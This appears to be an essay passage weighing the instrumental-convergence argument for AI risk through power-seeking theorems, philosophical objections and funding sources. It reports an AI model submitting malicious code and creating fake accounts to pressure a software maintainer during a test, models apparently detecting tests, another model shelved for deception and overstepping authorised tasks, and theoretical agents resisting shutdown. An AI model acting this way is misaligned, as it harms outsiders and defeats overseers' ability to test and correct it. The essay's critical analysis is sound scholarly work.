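It is less clear that these products have goals in the sense the argument needs. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine that plays chess or manages money would have to want anything, since most technology works without desires. An agent that books a flight behaves as if it had a goal until the booking is made. Whether future systems will have goals that last for years is still a matter of judgement.

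### Is power useful for most goals?

The best-known theorem about this premise comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2021. They imagined an agent moving between a finite number of states, such as positions in a video game. Each state gives it some reward, and the agent always follows the plan that earns the most. They defined the agent's power in a state *s* as:

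Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, including R(*s*). The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

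Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so this agent has more power.

The theorem about shutdown depends on counting the final states open to an agent. In a simple case, an agent can spend the rest of time in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and four different rewards are assigned to those states at random. The off state gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible assignments. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this and applied it to the game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final state and staying alive leaves thousands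 of others open.

Anyone with some patience can check the four-state case on paper, and a mathematician can check the full proof, without knowing who paid for it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the proof covers agents that always choose the best plan, whereas real systems rarely learn the best plan and designers don't choose rewards at random. They also wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

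Tarsney wanted a result that didn't depend on this kind of reward. He gave an agent random preferences over outcomes and asked which choices it would probably make. He defined an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. He proved that agents with random preferences tend to favour more power under several versions of this definition.

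He also proved that no such ranking can cover every choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, leaving the other nine at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first option, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives it 11 chances in 12. An agent that wants only one of the ten should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of about 11%. Which option gives the agent more power therefore depends on what it wants.

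The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would do better with anything else, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The theorem therefore helps predict a good deal about a system that could realistically take over the world, but much less about one with rivals, for which grabbing power is risky.

The premise therefore holds up well, partly because it is so modest. Gallow observes that if power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. But free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and we don't expect robots to stockpile them.

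### Will the systems act on it?

Something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. Gallow would find a billion pounds or dollars useful but isn't trying to get it, because trying would take time and might fail. Better technology and more resources would be useful to a machine sent to fetch a quart of milk, but acquiring them would only delay the errand.

Gallow also tested the premise formally by giving an imaginary superintelligence random desires. In a single choice between two actions, it was equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them would keep it alive. But he found that it was biased toward actions that left less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that led to more choices later.

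The third bias looks most like a desire for power. Suppose a machine with random desires is offered a different prize each day for five days, and taking one ends the game. It takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, so it has a four-in-five chance of waiting. But the same bias can work against survival. Suppose the machine can either stop safely or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Playing offers more possible choices later, and Gallow showed that a machine with random desires would tend to play.

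Gallow warns against reading even these biases as predictions. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still probably won't say it. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that his result assumes total ignorance about what the AI wants. Companies train their systems to finish tasks in the world, which could make power more or less attractive to them than to a random agent.

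Other philosophers question the step from usefulness to action. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove goal preservation from Bostrom's list. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, contends that the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the frightening conclusion.

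Thorstad (2026) makes the most important objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Even if an agent seeks some power, that doesn't mean it would seek enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad likes being paid but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about countries, which want power without always wanting to obliterate their rivals.

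He also objects to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting possible goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If robbery, blackmail and murder were all listed as options, most ways of shuffling his values among them would favour a crime. That wouldn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random, just as training doesn't shuffle an AI's goals at random.

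This is a good reply to the theorem, but it leaves open what training does produce. Systems do learn the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, that learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. He thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand morality much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to experiment on to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

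An incident a few weeks after Thorstad's paper makes that kind of evidence look weaker. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

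A model can give the right moral answer and still act wrongly, so GPT-4o's answer about tumours is poor evidence of how it would act. The incident supports a weak version of the third premise, that capable systems sometimes use harmful means to complete a task. It doesn't show a system seeking power for its own purposes, let alone power over humanity. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, which is encouraging, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may have come from the models detecting the test.

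An ordinary reader can't repeat this experiment and has to trust the institute. But Anthropic had commercial reasons to dispute the findings, and in its own assessment in October it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so the basic facts are fairly safe to accept.

### Could safeguards fail?

Almost anyone would accept that safeguards *may* fail. AI safety specialists chose to run the institute's test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the test ended up involving a stranger's software.

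A catastrophe would require safeguards to fail repeatedly against a system that was trying to defeat them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People notice that an AI isn't doing what they meant and try to switch it off or change its goals. The AI resists, and if it has also become far more intelligent than people, it can foresee and prevent their attempts. This last step relies on the intelligence explosion argument, so anyone who doubts that argument should also be less confident that safeguards would fail.

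The theorem is little help in assessing this premise. Turner and colleagues wrote that agents of the kind they studied would generally prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible". Whether they could depends on locks, networks and the people in charge, none of which the theorem models.

Thorstad suggests a simple safeguard to show how fragile the argument from counting states is. Designers could replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. Dreamland has more states than the world outside, so by the theorem's logic most reward functions would favour going there. If that is right, the problem has an easy solution. But if a clever agent would realise that one sheep-counting state is much like another, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

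Defenders can accept the second possibility and stop counting states. An agent that wants paperclips in the real world would get none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland had. But this defence needs a claim about which goals real systems will have, so the argument again depends on how training shapes those goals.

Alignment tests have already caught a problem at least once. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. But Thorstad grants that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them, so this case is little evidence that tests would catch a model able to pass them dishonestly.

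### What the premises leave unstated

For their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for background assumptions of this kind. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and removed duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about the subject. At least two of the three read each remaining paper.

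Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, server farms, investment and politics. The first premise therefore rests on an unstated assumption that somebody will keep supplying these. One of the few exceptions was an earlier paper by Thorstad, which argued that hardware progress was slowing and research was becoming less productive.

The papers also tended to portray AI as a lone agent facing humanity, although a company owns the system, runs it in a building and can usually turn it off. The fourth premise assumes that the owners will be unable or unwilling to do so in time. That may be true, since a company might keep a profitable system running despite warning signs, but the premise needs an argument about companies as well as machines.

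Many papers linked the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, often without explaining how a machine would come to have either. Bareis and colleagues are right to criticise this, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on consciousness or self-awareness, because the agent in the theorem only collects rewards.

Numerical estimates were another weakness. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another estimated that language agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look objective and turn their authors into "experts". The gap between the two figures suggests that they depended mostly on the authors' judgement.

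The review left out books, forum posts and reports such as Carlsmith's, where much of the detailed argument is, and its coverage ended before the agents and incidents of 2025 and 2026. It concludes that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible ones. Leaving out chips and politics makes a forecast less reliable, but including them could make the danger look smaller or larger.

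### Who paid for the evidence?

The table applies an independence test to each source by asking whether its support came through the donors already named.

| Source | Bearing on the argument | Who paid or employed the authors | Link to those donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Sets it out | Open Philanthropy | Direct |
| Turner and colleagues | Support the second premise | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Long-Term Future Fund, Center for Human-Compatible AI, US National Science Foundation | Yes, except for the last |
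| Gallow | Doubts the third | A fellowship at the Center for AI Safety | Yes |
| Thorstad | Doubts the third | Vanderbilt University | Partial, through an Oxford institute that issued an earlier version |
| Southan and colleagues | Doubt part of the third | A project of the Future Impact Group and the same Oxford institute | Yes |
| Swoboda and colleagues | Examine popular objections | Mostly universities; one author is at the Future of Life Institute | Partial |
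| Bareis and colleagues | Criticise the assumptions | German research ministry | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weak support for the third and fourth | British government | None through its funding |
| Anthropic | Confirms the incident | Itself | Tallinn was an early investor |

The donors have supported much of the criticism of the argument as well as the work defending it. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, lists Gallow as a research fellow investigating instrumental convergence, and he concluded that the thesis was mostly false. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to effective altruism and support from Open Philanthropy, published Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) as a working paper. Rejecting all work connected to these donors would mean rejecting both the theorem and most of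 the best objections to it.

This also suggests that the donors haven't filtered out this line of criticism, though they may have filtered out others. The people involved form a small circle. Tarsney thanks Thorstad and Sharadin for comments, and Gallow thanks Sharadin and the director of the Center for AI Safety.

The British institute is independently funded, but its outlook may be less independent. Thorstad cites a 2023 Politico article about the influence of Silicon Valley "doomers" on the British government's AI plans. That influence could affect which tests the institute chooses to run, but it is much less likely to affect whether a model created fake accounts.

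A company's admission that its model behaved badly is good evidence, because such an admission is usually against the company's commercial interest.

Testimony from senior scientists is another kind of evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made his career in universities and at Google. Swoboda and colleagues report that he left the company in 2023 mainly so he could criticise it freely. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he thought superintelligence was closer than expected and nobody knew how to control it.

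Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed warnings in 2023 and later chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2025 he founded a safety nonprofit, LawZero, with backers including Open Philanthropy. His public warnings came before LawZero's funding, so the funding can't explain them.

Both men know a great deal about how neural networks learn, so their opinions are valuable on the first premise and on whether anyone has a reliable method of control. They have less expertise on whether a superintelligent system would want power, and other senior researchers disagree with them about that. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

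### Where a fact about origins could matter

A critique of the argument's cultural origins cannot weaken the second premise, because a reader can redo the counting. It may even strengthen the first premise. If Gebru and Torres are right that an ideology drives people to build AGI, those people will probably keep trying when profits disappoint.

The third and fourth premises are more vulnerable to debunking because readers have to estimate how far a system would go and how well people would respond. Many readers probably rely partly on the AI safety community for those estimates, and a successful debunking argument would remove that support.

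The community's confidence could greatly change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader gives the first premise a probability of 95%, the second 95% if the first is true, and each of the third and fourth 30% if all the premises before it are true. Multiplying the four gives about 8%. If the reader would have given the third premise 10% and the fourth 15% without the community's confidence, the result would have been about 1.4%, a sixth as large.

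These numbers are invented, and another reader might have borrowed much less. The reader can also raise an estimate again based on evidence that reached them another way. If they raised the third premise from 10% to 20% because of the British institute's replays, the result would double to about 2.7%. To reverse that increase, a critic would have to find a fault in the replays.
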